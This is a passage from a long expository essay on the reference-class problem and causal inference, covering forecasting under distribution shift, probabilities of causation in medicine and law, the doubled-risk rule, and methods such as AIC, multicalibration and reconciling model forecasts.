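| Both causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the reliable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule that uses everything is best until t reaches about 1.2, and it still does better than the rule that uses only causes until t is about 2.4. So the unreliable symptom is still worth using when the change is moderate. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in real data.

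The second row best suits a forecaster who needs a rule that works however much the variables change. Kostin and colleagues give a simple recipe for choosing the variables for this rule from a selection diagram, which works if there are no hidden common causes and the outcome still depends on its causes in the same way. The forecaster removes any direct effect of the outcome that S points to, along with everything that effect influences, and keeps all the other variables. This set serves the same purpose for a changing population as the Markov blanket does for a fixed one.

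The diagram doesn't show how large the change will be, so the forecaster can't use it to choose between the first row and the second. The forecaster can make that choice with a few cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues train several candidate rules on the old population, then use patients with known outcomes from the new one to discard the rules that predict badly. The number of patients required is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the rules, and they prove that no method can work with far fewer.

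Large changes are therefore the easiest to handle, because a bad rule is quick to detect. In simulations of the skin-cancer example, four patients were enough to reject the unreliable rules after a large change. After a medium-sized change, four were too few, and the errors were much smaller with eight. The simulations used a simple linear model with four predictors, and a real hospital would presumably need more patients.

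### Proofs that adapting requires causal knowledge

Several theorems seem to conflict with the results on real data. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent (a person or program that makes decisions) must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt well to a large enough range of changes. They measure adaptation by regret, the gap between the agent's average payoff and the best possible one.

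The idea of the proof is that an agent's choices reveal what it knows. Suppose a forecaster wins a point for correctly predicting whether there will be a storm, without seeing any instruments. Someone announces that they will force the pressure down with probability q and otherwise make sure the weather stays clear. A storm then has probability q × P(storm | do(pressure low)), and the forecaster should predict one only if this is more than 0.5. If a perfect forecaster starts predicting storms when q passes 0.83, then

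P(storm | do(pressure low)) = 0.5 / 0.83 = 0.60

The same test works for the needle. If the forecaster switches at the same point whether someone forces the needle down or up, the needle has no effect on storms. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to reconstruct the graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the payoff. If the agent is good but not perfect, they recover an approximate model that may lack some weaker causal links.

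They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess their risks without first experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment affects various diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem requires the agent to do well after every change of a certain kind to any of the relevant variables, and after every random mixture of such changes. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

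A related theorem drops the changes altogether. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many different goals, each with several steps, in one environment that stays the same. They show how to work out from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

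Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If a result has probability 0.5, an agent that handles goals of up to 51 steps with a failure rate of 10% must contain an estimate of that probability accurate to within about 0.11. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such estimate. The theorem assumes an environment that never changes, so it doesn't show that the agent could cope with a new one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the agent has to work out from experience what kind of environment it is in and store what it learns in memory.

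These theorems are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, partly because the theorem about adapting requires success after every possible change, while the 16 datasets contain only changes that happened. A model can do well on all 16 and still fail if someone reverses what a symptom indicates.

The two kinds of work also test different things. Nastl and Hardt's results count against ignoring effects. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent must know how to revise its forecasts when it learns what has changed, but not that it should ignore effects.

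Suppose nobody at the second weather station can measure the pressure directly. A forecaster who understands the barometer can still calculate the correct chances of a storm after learning that the barometer is right 80% of the time and that the pressure is low on half of all days. The chances are 49% if the needle falls and 16% if it doesn't. A forecaster who doesn't know about the change and keeps using the first station's figures would say 54% and 6%, which are off by 5 and 10 percentage points. One who ignores the needle because it isn't a cause, and always gives the first station's overall rate of 21.5%, would be off by about 28 and 6 points, so using the needle without understanding it is much better overall than ignoring it.

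But if somebody has connected the second barometer backwards, so that it is right only 20% of the time, the correct chances are 16% if the needle falls and 49% if it doesn't. The first station's figures are then wrong by 38 and 43 percentage points, and it is safer to ignore the needle.

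## From group averages to one person's response

Suppose a drug trial enrolls the right class of patients, and its results apply to everyone else like them. It finds that 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that two different drugs would produce this result: one that has no effect on anybody, and one that saves 10% of patients and kills a different 10%.

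Enrolling more patients wouldn't show how the drug affects each person, because a person's response is what would happen to them both with and without the drug, and nobody can observe both. Narrowing the reference class may not help either. Even if no known fact about the patients changes their death rate with or without the drug, the class may still contain an unknown mix of people the drug would save and people it would kill.

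### How many people a treatment helps

There are four kinds of patient. Some would recover with or without the treatment, and some wouldn't recover either way. The treatment helps people who would recover only with it, and it harms people who would recover only without it.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use the term "probability of necessity and sufficiency" (PNS) for the chance that the treatment helps a given patient in this sense. When the treatment helps, it is sufficient for recovery because the patient recovers with it, and necessary because the patient wouldn't recover without it.

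Suppose that 49 of 100 patients would recover if they all had the treatment, and 21 would recover if none of them did. Then:

```
recover either way + helped = 49
recover either way + harmed = 21
```

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the treatment helps 28 more patients than it harms. It can't harm fewer than zero, so it helps at least 28. It helps at most 49, because everyone it helps is among the 49 who recover with it. Those people are also among the 79 who don't recover without it, but 49 is the tighter limit. With y for recovery, x for treatment and x' for no treatment, the general bounds are:

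```
PNS is at least   P(y|do(x)) − P(y|do(x')), or 0 if that is higher

PNS is at most    the smaller of P(y|do(x)) and 1 − P(y|do(x'))
```

The trial is consistent with both of these extremes and with everything in between:

| Patients who | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 21 | 0 |
| Recover only with treatment (helped) | 28 | 49 |
| Recover only without treatment (harmed) | 0 | 21 |
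| Don't recover either way | 51 | 30 |

If the treatment can never harm anyone, an assumption called monotonicity, the answer is exactly 28%. The range also shrinks to a single number if the outcome is certain either with or without treatment, though this is true of few reference classes. For example, if nobody recovered without treatment, every recovery among treated patients would be due to the treatment.

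### Learning from what people choose

Tian and Pearl showed that a trial becomes more informative when analysts combine it with records of people who chose their own treatment. People's choices may reveal something about how they would respond, even though those choices make the records misleading about average effects.

In the example where 10% of patients die in both halves of the trial, suppose nobody dies outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug. If the drug had no effect, 10% of these patients would die whatever they chose. So the drug must save some people and kill others, and the patients must somehow be choosing correctly.

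Mueller and Pearl's main example is an imaginary drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of men survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures for women are almost identical. A survey then finds that 70% of men and 70% of women choose to take the drug. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it. Among the men, 70% survive whether they take it or not.

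The survey can't show what would have happened to people who made the other choice, but the trial makes it possible to work that out:

| | Share of their sex | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% (survey) | 0% (inferred) |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% (inferred) | 70% (survey) |
| All women | 100% | 48.9% (trial) | 21% (trial) |
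| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% (survey) | 0% (inferred) |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% (inferred) | 70% (survey) |
| All men | 100% | 49% (trial) | 21% (trial) |

Take the men who choose the drug. If no man took it, 21% of all men would survive. The men who avoid it and survive already make up 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of all men. That leaves no survivors among the others:

P(survive without the drug | chose it) = (0.21 − 0.21) / 0.70 = 0

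The same subtraction gives the other inferred figures. The 49% of men who choose the drug and survive would all have died without it. Another 21% of men avoid the drug and survive, and it would have killed them. Among women, the drug would save 28% and kill none, a difference from men that could not be seen in the trial alone.

Tian and Pearl's general bounds for combined data are:

```
PNS is at least the largest of:
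    0
    P(y|do(x)) − P(y|do(x'))
    P(y) − P(y|do(x'))
    P(y|do(x)) − P(y)

PNS is at most the smallest of:
    P(y|do(x))
    1 − P(y|do(x'))
    P(x and y) + P(x' and y')
    P(y|do(x)) − P(y|do(x')) + P(x and y') + P(x' and y)
```

Here P(y) is the share of people who recover when they choose for themselves, and y' means no recovery. For men, the third lower bound is the largest. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, and when none of them take the drug, 21% survive, so the drug must save at least 49% of men.

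Mueller and Pearl picked numbers that lead to exact answers. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) keeps the same trial results but changes the survey, so that 20% of people take the drug and recover, 50% take it and don't recover, 10% avoid it and recover, and 20% avoid it and don't recover. We can then infer only that the drug helps between 28% and 40% of people and harms between 0% and 12%.

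The method also needs two strong assumptions. One is that people respond to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that medical experts rarely rely on this, because taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect the results. The other is that the trial and the survey cover the same kinds of people. Dawid and Senn consider this even less plausible than the usual assumption that the people in a study resemble the doctor's patient. They cite an arthritis trial, TARGET, that compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centers and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts had almost identical designs, but their patients differed at the start, and even patients taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts. A trial and a market survey would presumably differ more.

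The data can sometimes show that the assumptions don't all hold. If they all hold, the survival rate with the drug in the trial can't be lower than the share of all people who chose the drug and survived. Both figures are 49% for men, so if the true rate in the trial had been 45%, at least one assumption would have to be false.

### Whether a doctor needs to know

Dawid and Senn call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided". In their view, a doctor needs to know only how likely patients like this one are to recover with the treatment and without it. A man's chance of survival is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, so a doctor who knows nothing else about him should give him the drug.

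Using the probabilities of benefit and harm could lead to a different decision. Suppose a doctor who wants to do no harm counts each man the drug kills as heavily as three it saves. The drug saves 49 men in 100 and kills 21, and 49 is less than 3 × 21, so the doctor withholds it. As a result, 21 men in 100 survive instead of 49. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

They also point out that a patient's preference is an attribute like any other, so a doctor who knows it can use it to choose a narrower reference class. Men who want the drug have a 70% chance of survival with it and none without it, and the chances are reversed for men who don't want it, so each man should get the option he prefers. Under this policy 70% of men survive, the same as in the survey. The drug kills 21% of men only if those who would avoid it are made to take it.

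Mueller and Pearl's best argument is about what to investigate next. If a drug helps some people and harms others, finding a marker that separates them could save many lives. Giving the drug to every man would result in 49% survival, and a perfect marker would raise that to 70%. It would not raise women's survival, because the drug harms none of them. The trial results alone would give a researcher no reason to look for the marker in one sex rather than the other.

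They also argue that doctors miscalculate the "number needed to treat", meant to be the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death. The usual formula divides 1 by the difference in survival rates, which gives 1/0.28, or about 3.6 men. But the drug prevents a death in 49% of men, so the correct number is about two. The usual figure is still right for counting net lives saved, because it subtracts the men the drug kills.

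The dispute continued after 2022. Mueller and Pearl wrote that a counterfactual approach, which considers what would have happened under the other treatment, is "vital for effective decision-making policies". *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their comparison was unfair because they used the survey data only in the counterfactual analysis. It reports a proof that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about harm if they use the same data. For example, comparing survival rates within each row of the table above shows that the drug is bad for men who avoid it.

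The remaining disagreement is partly about values. Mueller and Pearl imagine that the drug with a 10% death rate in both halves of the trial also relieves pain. They expect everyone to accept it if it has no effect on survival, but many people to refuse it if it saves some patients and kills others. Yet without further information, a patient's chance of dying is 10% with or without the drug in both cases, so someone who cares only about survival and pain should take it in both. Refusing it in the second case makes sense only for someone who thinks that dying from a drug is worse than dying from the disease.

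*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that decisions based on such preferences can be coherent, and argues that statisticians shouldn't tell people which preferences to have. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem that worried Dawid and Senn. A doctor who gives triple weight to harm in the example loses 28 more men in every 100.

### Forecasting averages without individual responses

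In *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects*, Höltgen and Robert Williamson (2024) question whether individual responses exist at all. If a patient in the untreated half of a trial had been given the drug, their recovery time might have depended on their mood, or on whether the nurse who gave the drug was friendly. No model specifies all these details or how likely each of them is, so Höltgen and Williamson conclude that the question of how many days this patient would have taken to recover has no definite answer.

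They propose the more modest goal of forecasting the average outcome in a particular group of people if everyone in it has a given treatment. Suppose a forecasting rule based on age predicts a recovery rate of 49% for the people in a trial if they all take a drug. Patients in a certain town are slightly older, and the rule predicts 46% for them. They all take the drug and 44% recover. The trial's figure was therefore five percentage points too high for the town, three because its patients were older and two because the rule was wrong for them.

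Researchers can measure both errors once the results are in, without knowing what would have happened to the same patients without the drug. Statisticians often call the inability to observe a patient's outcomes both with and without the drug the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Höltgen and Williamson argue that this is not a problem for forecasting, because seeing both outcomes for past patients would not help to predict outcomes for future ones. They put their conclusion in the title of another paper, *Causal models predict average outcomes, not individual effects*.

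This approach gives a doctor the same two numbers that Dawid and Senn recommend. But the checks cover only the treatment people actually receive. If everyone in the town takes the drug, nobody can check the forecast for going without it, and the doctor needs both forecasts to choose. The approach also leaves the choice of reference class to the forecaster. Höltgen and Williamson say that describing a person by a particular set of attributes is "a deliberate action".

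### Whether an exposure caused an illness

Someone who is already ill may want to know whether a chemical at work caused the illness. Forecasts of averages can't settle that question, but courts have to decide such cases. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for American judges, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain that epidemiology mainly addresses whether something can cause a disease, rather than whether it did so in a particular person.

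In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) argue that predicting what an action will do doesn't require counterfactuals, but that a court needs them to decide whether an exposure caused someone's illness. They warn that the court's answers are partly arbitrary, and that knowing more about how the exposure works can usually reduce the arbitrariness but not eliminate it.

The court wants the probability that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity, and lawyers and epidemiologists usually call it the probability of causation. Suppose 30% of exposed people fall ill, compared with 20% of others, and there is no confounding. Then 20% of the exposed people would also have fallen ill without the exposure. Among 100 exposed people, the extremes are:

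| Exposed people who | Fewest cases caused | Most cases caused |
|---|---|---|
| Fall ill with or without exposure | 20 | 0 |
| Fall ill only with exposure | 10 | 30 |
| Fall ill only without exposure | 0 | 20 |
| Stay well in both cases | 70 | 50 |

In the first column the exposure caused 10 of the 30 illnesses, so the probability of causation is one third. In the second it caused all 30, so the probability is 1. The second column also requires the exposure to prevent 20 illnesses. That is more plausible for a medicine than for an industrial poison, but the illness rates alone can't rule it out.

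As with recovery, records of what people chose can narrow the range. In an example from Tian and Pearl, Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% die without it. The trial alone shows only that the probability of causation is at least 12.5% for someone who took the drug in the trial and died. A survey adds data on 1,000 people who chose the drug, two of whom died, and 1,000 who avoided it, 28 of whom died. At the trial's rate of 1.4%, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among people who avoided it already account for that total. So both people who took the drug and died, including Mr. A, would have survived without it, and the probability of causation is 1.

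Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers, and a small change in them would overturn the conclusion. If the true death rate without the drug were 1.5%, 30 of the 2,000 would have died without it. The two extra deaths could be those of the two drug takers who died, and the probability of causation could be anything from 0 to 1.

The same figures show how hard it can be to find the right class for someone deciding whether to take the drug. Mr. B has avoided it and survived. Neither the 0.2% risk from the survey nor the 1.6% risk from the trial necessarily applies to him, because neither group consists of people who avoided the drug and survived. If all 2,000 people took it, 32 would die, including 30 of those who had avoided it. Those 30 might include all 28 people who died without it, or none of them. The drug would therefore kill between 2 and 30 of the 972 people who avoided it and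 survived, so Mr. B's risk from starting it is between 0.2% and 3.1%. Tian and Pearl note that a randomized trial among people like him would measure this risk directly.

### The doubled-risk rule

In American civil cases, claimants usually must show that an exposure more likely than not caused their illness. Some courts have turned this into a rule about relative risk (RR), the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 decision, *Cook v. United States*, about a nerve disorder that some people developed after swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it had a greater than 50% chance of having caused any given case among vaccinated people.

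The arithmetic comes from the lower bound. With no confounding,

probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

If RR is more than 2, this is more than 50%, which is enough to show that causation is more likely than not, provided that the claimant is typical of the people in the study. But a claimant with a lower relative risk shouldn't necessarily lose. In the example with rates of 30% and 20%, RR is 1.5, so a court that required an RR above 2 would reject every claim, even though the exposure might have caused every illness.

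A defender of the rule could assume that the exposure never prevents the illness. Only the first column of the example is then possible, so the probability that a claimant would have stayed well without the exposure is exactly one third. But the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins pointed out in 1988 that an exposure can cause more cases than it adds to the total.

One reason is timing. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains, courts also count an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have happened later. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins, where one twin in each pair is exposed. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies, and the other dies some years later but before the study ends. In the second pair, both survive. One twin has died in each group, so the relative risk is 1. Yet the exposure caused the only death in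 the exposed group by bringing it forward.

The same could be true of the 20 exposed people in the first column who would have fallen ill anyway. If the exposure made them ill sooner, it caused all 30 illnesses without preventing any. Requiring a doubled risk therefore makes sense only if the exposure neither prevents illnesses nor brings them forward, or if there is evidence that it does either too rarely to matter. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* similarly concludes that the requirement depends on restrictive biological assumptions.

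Schachtman Law calls Greenland's objections "speculative" and lists scientists who have endorsed the idea of a risk-doubling dose. A stronger defense of the rule is that the claimant has the burden of proof. If the only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5, the probability of causation could be anywhere from one third to 1. That doesn't show that causation is more likely than not, so the claim should fail. This argument justifies rejecting claims that have no other support, but it doesn't justify treating a relative risk below 2 as evidence that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, recommends weighing the statistics alongside everything else known about the case.

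More detailed knowledge can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete causal graphs to rule out some possibilities that the illness rates allow. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) divides people into subgroups, calculates the bounds for each and combines them.

Suppose that half of the workers at a factory carry a certain gene. Among carriers, 50% of exposed workers and 20% of unexposed workers fall ill. Among non-carriers, the figures are 10% and 20%. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%, but if there is no confounding within either subgroup, the exposure must have caused at least 30 of the 50 illnesses in every 100 exposed carriers. It may have caused none of the 10 illnesses in every 100 exposed non-carriers. The exposure therefore caused at least 30 of every 60 illnesses among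 exposed workers, which raises the lower bound from one third to one half.

A court that applied the doubled-risk rule to the figures for all workers would reject a carrier's claim, because the relative risk is 1.5. The claim would succeed if the court used the figures for carriers, whose relative risk is 2.5.

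## Resolving disagreement without causal models

The carrier in the factory example wins or loses depending on whether the court uses the figures for all workers or only those for carriers, and lawyers can exploit such choices. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Edward Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill. To make her risk without the spill look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. The jury has to choose between classes that all sound reasonable, because no competent lawyer would propose an absurd one, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi.

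### Choosing a class by its score

Cheng argues that statisticians already have tools for this. A statistical model that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too complex "overfits", meaning that it treats chance features of the data as patterns. In the same way, a broad class ignores useful information and a narrow one reflects the accidents of a few cases. Statisticians balance the two dangers with formulas such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score is better:

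AIC = 2 × (number of rates estimated) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded outcomes, so it measures fit.

This gives a definite answer where Reichenbach's rule was vague. In the earlier example, 30% of 10,000 patients relapsed, compared with 10 of the 40 who shared Jones's age, sex and kidney trouble. Giving those 40 their own rate improves the fit by about 0.5 points but adds a penalty of 2, so Jones's forecast should be 30%. With about 160 such patients and the same 25% relapse rate, the improvement would just outweigh the penalty, and his forecast would be 25%.

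The score can also lead to Salmon's broadest homogeneous class. Dividing the 1,000 patients on penicillin by strain improves the fit by about 680 points and adds a penalty of 2. Dividing each strain by hospital adds a penalty of 4 without improving the fit, because patients with the same strain recover at the same rate in each hospital.

Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but thinks a court only needs to decide which side's reference class is better. That may be enough to settle a lawsuit, though both sides could propose bad classes.

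In his reply, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) calls the AIC a respectable option but prefers to start with the attributes. In his method, the forecaster finds every attribute that correlates with the outcome, drops those that add nothing to the others, and uses the class of people who share the rest. If that class has too few members, as in his example of the Texan philosopher, the forecaster has to combine the figures for broader classes, a problem Franklin says nobody has solved.

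Both writers discuss Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his prison sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, in effect using a reference class that contained only Shonubi. After that sentence was rejected for lack of "specific evidence", a government statistician used data on 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, and Franklin thinks it reasonable to assume in advance that this job was irrelevant. That assumption presumably comes from some idea of how smuggling works, so causal knowledge may still be involved before the statistical analysis begins.

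### Deep neural networks

These methods work poorly when a dataset has far more attributes than people, as genetic datasets often do. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (*Synthese*, 2023), the philosopher Oliver Buchholz argues that a classical statistical model must then either include every relevant attribute and overfit, or avoid overfitting by leaving some of them out.

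Buchholz thinks that deep neural networks can sometimes escape. These programs pass data through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the strength of the connections, called weights, to reduce errors. The argument goes through the traditional criteria for a good class:

- **Narrowness.** The network starts with every recorded attribute, which is like starting with an extremely narrow class.
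- **Reliability.** Large datasets provide enough cases for reliable statistics.
- **Homogeneity.** Training continues until the error on the training data is as low as possible, so the network should use every relevant attribute. Training also tends to produce small weights, so irrelevant attributes should have little influence.

The main evidence is that very large networks often predict new cases well even though they fit their training data perfectly. Errors on new cases peak when a network is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fall again as the network grows, typically below their previous minimum.

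Buchholz concludes that neural networks can remedy the reference-class problem in some settings with very many attributes, but it remains serious in many others. For example, training can stop at a poor solution, and slight changes to an image can fool some networks.

A large enough network can fit the same training data perfectly in many different ways, so a perfect fit doesn't show that it has found all and only the relevant attributes. Good average accuracy doesn't show this either, because equally accurate models can give the same person very different forecasts. Computer scientists call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. It closely resembles the reference-class problem, with models in place of classes.

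Simpler models also disagree. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) cite a comparison of three validated risk scores for heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

### Forecasts that are right on average in many groups

One response is to require more than overall accuracy. Multicalibration, which computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires forecasts to be right on average in every group on a list, even if the groups overlap:

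average forecast in S ≈ share of S with the outcome, for every listed group S

A program looks for a listed group where the average forecast is wrong, shifts all the forecasts in that group by the size of the error, and repeats until it finds no such group. The forecaster no longer has to choose between two classes, because a single model can match the statistics for both.

Unfortunately, so can many other models. In the earlier example, 10% of 10,000 people have a disease, compared with 30% of the 1,000 people in class A and 40% of the 1,500 in class B. Suppose 250 people, including Jones, are in both:

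| | People | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes | 250 | 72% | 40% |
| A only | 750 | 16% | 26.7% |
| B only | 1,250 | 33.6% | 40% |
| Neither | 7,750 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Both models predict 300 cases in A, 600 in B and 1,000 overall, exactly as recorded, but one gives Jones a 72% chance of having the disease and the other 40%. If someone has counted the cases among the 250, adding that group to the list would resolve the disagreement. But the same problem can arise with each of Jones's other attributes. To guarantee a unique model, the list would have to include groups of one person, and no realistic amount of data could show that forecasts were right for all of those groups.

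### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, found a way to use disagreements like this to improve the models. If two models give very different forecasts for a large group, the outcomes in that group must count against at least one of them. The two sides first choose a tolerance, ε, for differences between forecasts, and a share of the population, α, below which they will accept larger differences. The procedure is then:

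1. Find everyone whose two forecasts differ by more than ε. Stop if these people make up less than α of the population.
2. Split them into those for whom the first model's forecast is higher and those for whom the second's is higher.
3. In each part, compare each model's average forecast with the share of people who had the outcome.
4. Find the model and part with the largest error, measured as the part's share of the population times the square of the gap. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in that part by the gap.
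5. Go back to step 1.

Without the split, differences in opposite directions could cancel out when averaged.

Suppose that for one tenth of the population the first model gives 70%, the second gives 30%, and the true rate is 40%. The first model is further off, so the procedure lowers its forecasts for these people by 0.3. Its mean squared error is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, counting an outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. This falls by

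0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009

The forecasts are now 40% and 30%. If the tolerance is five percentage points, another round raises the second model's forecasts to 40% and reduces its error by 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001.

The procedure must stop because squared error can't fall below zero and every round removes at least a fixed amount. If the models disagree about at least α of the population, the larger part contains at least α/2. The two average forecasts there differ by more than ε, so they can't both be within ε/2 of the true rate. Correcting the worse one therefore reduces its error by at least

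(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

Roth and colleagues round the corrections for technical reasons, which halves this guaranteed reduction. If α is 10%, ε is ten percentage points and each model starts with an error of 0.2, the procedure needs at most 6,400 rounds, which a computer can run easily.

The outcomes must come from cases that neither side used to build its model. The number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²), regardless of how complicated the models are or how many attributes they use. When α is 10%, this is about 100 times as many as are needed to estimate the rate in a single class containing 10% of the population.

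Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried the procedure on five standard datasets on topics such as crime, income and credit. It worked quickly, and the models became almost identical in all their predictions. They also reconciled larger sets of models one after another. If one model was accurate for a large enough minority group, the others became more accurate for that group too, which averaging the models doesn't guarantee.

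For Venn's John Smith, one model could use the figures for Englishmen and the other the figures for consumptives. The two models disagree about consumptive Englishmen, so the procedure requires data on what happened to consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, which Venn lacked. The procedure amounts to Reichenbach's advice to collect more statistics, with a rule for choosing which ones.

### Agreement about most people

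The reference-class problem is therefore less serious for someone who makes many forecasts. An insurer with enough data need never be left with two equally good models that disagree about a large share of its clients. But Jones may be one of the few people about whom the models still disagree, and the problem remains unsolved for him.

Roth and colleagues call such a person Kasey. They can't say what his true probability is, but because so few people are in his position, an institution can treat those people differently. It could refer them to a panel of experts, or use whichever forecast is better for them.

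Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Roth and colleagues compare two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Records of rainfall can't show which world we live in. Two forecasters who give 50% every day already agree, so the procedure doesn't change their forecasts, even if a third forecaster could do much better.

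Likewise, two models that ignore resistance could agree that Jane Jones has an 86% chance of recovery, although only 5% of treated patients with resistant strains recover. Roth and colleagues suggest keeping a set of test data with each model so that anyone can challenge it later by specifying a group. If the group is large enough and the average forecast for it is wrong, the model is changed. A doctor could challenge the 86% by specifying the patients with resistant strains, if somebody had recorded their strains.

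### Reconciling estimates of treatment effects

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know its effect, and models of effects can disagree too. Chang and colleagues extend the procedure to these models. Since nobody can observe the effect on an individual patient, step 3 instead uses the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same recorded attributes.

Like the adjustment formula, this procedure works only if there is no confounding among people with the same attributes, the kind of assumption that causal graphs help justify. Chang and colleagues also warn that it may work less well if data are sparse or biased.

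An appendix to their paper gives a simpler version, which compares all the treated people in the disputed group with all the untreated ones. This can fail, as it does with the kidney-stone data. Suppose one model correctly estimates that open surgery raises the success rate by about six percentage points for small stones and four for large ones. Another uses the pooled figures and estimates that open surgery lowers the rate by five points for everyone. With a tolerance of five points, the models disagree about all 700 patients. Open surgery succeeded about five points less often than keyhole surgery in this group because doctors used it for harder cases. The procedure would therefore shift the correct model by about ten points in the wrong direction. If the analyst instead compares patients with stones of the same size, the procedure corrects the other model.

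Behzad and colleagues tested a causal version on two datasets and found that it efficiently brought conflicting estimates into agreement. But the models may agree on the wrong answer, as the kidney stone example shows.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

In September 2026 Benedikt Höltgen, whose work with Williamson on forecasting averages appears above, went further and argued in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability comes from a prediction method that first selects some facts about a situation and then turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably looked up the rate among women with her genetic mutation. Other doctors might have selected different facts and reached a different number, and neither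 number would be an objective property of the event.

Höltgen judges forecasts by whether they are calibrated on the sets of events that the forecaster cares about, meaning that the forecasts in each set add up to the number of events that occur. Venn's insurance office could therefore use either table, since it needed only the right total number of deaths.

Calibrated forecasts also help with repeated decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a day without a storm counts as a loss of 1, and being caught in a storm without one counts as a loss of 3. Carrying it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a storm is above 25%. In the earlier records of 20,000 days, someone who carried an umbrella whenever the barometer needle fell would have had a total loss of 5,480. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days when they are above 25% and on the days when they are below it, they correctly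 predict this total.

But a forecaster who ignores the barometer and gives 21.5% every day is calibrated too. Anyone following that forecast would never carry an umbrella and would lose 12,900. Höltgen accepts that forecasts should distinguish between cases as well as be calibrated.

A forecaster needs some reason to expect a calibrated method to stay calibrated. Höltgen shows that a badly calibrated method is unlikely to appear well calibrated in a large random sample. If forecasts are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a population, at most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below five points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. This reasoning fails if future cases come from a different population.

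The argument is convincing for insurers but weaker for patients. Höltgen concedes that it is unrealistic to expect calibration on a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. The suggested response is to judge the policy behind a decision rather than the decision itself, and to be more cautious when the stakes are high.

Jones's doctor still has two models, each calibrated on everyone, on class A and on class B. If the doctor treats patients whose risk is above 50%, Jones would be treated under one model but not the other. Jones may have no true probability, but the doctor must still decide whether to treat Jones.

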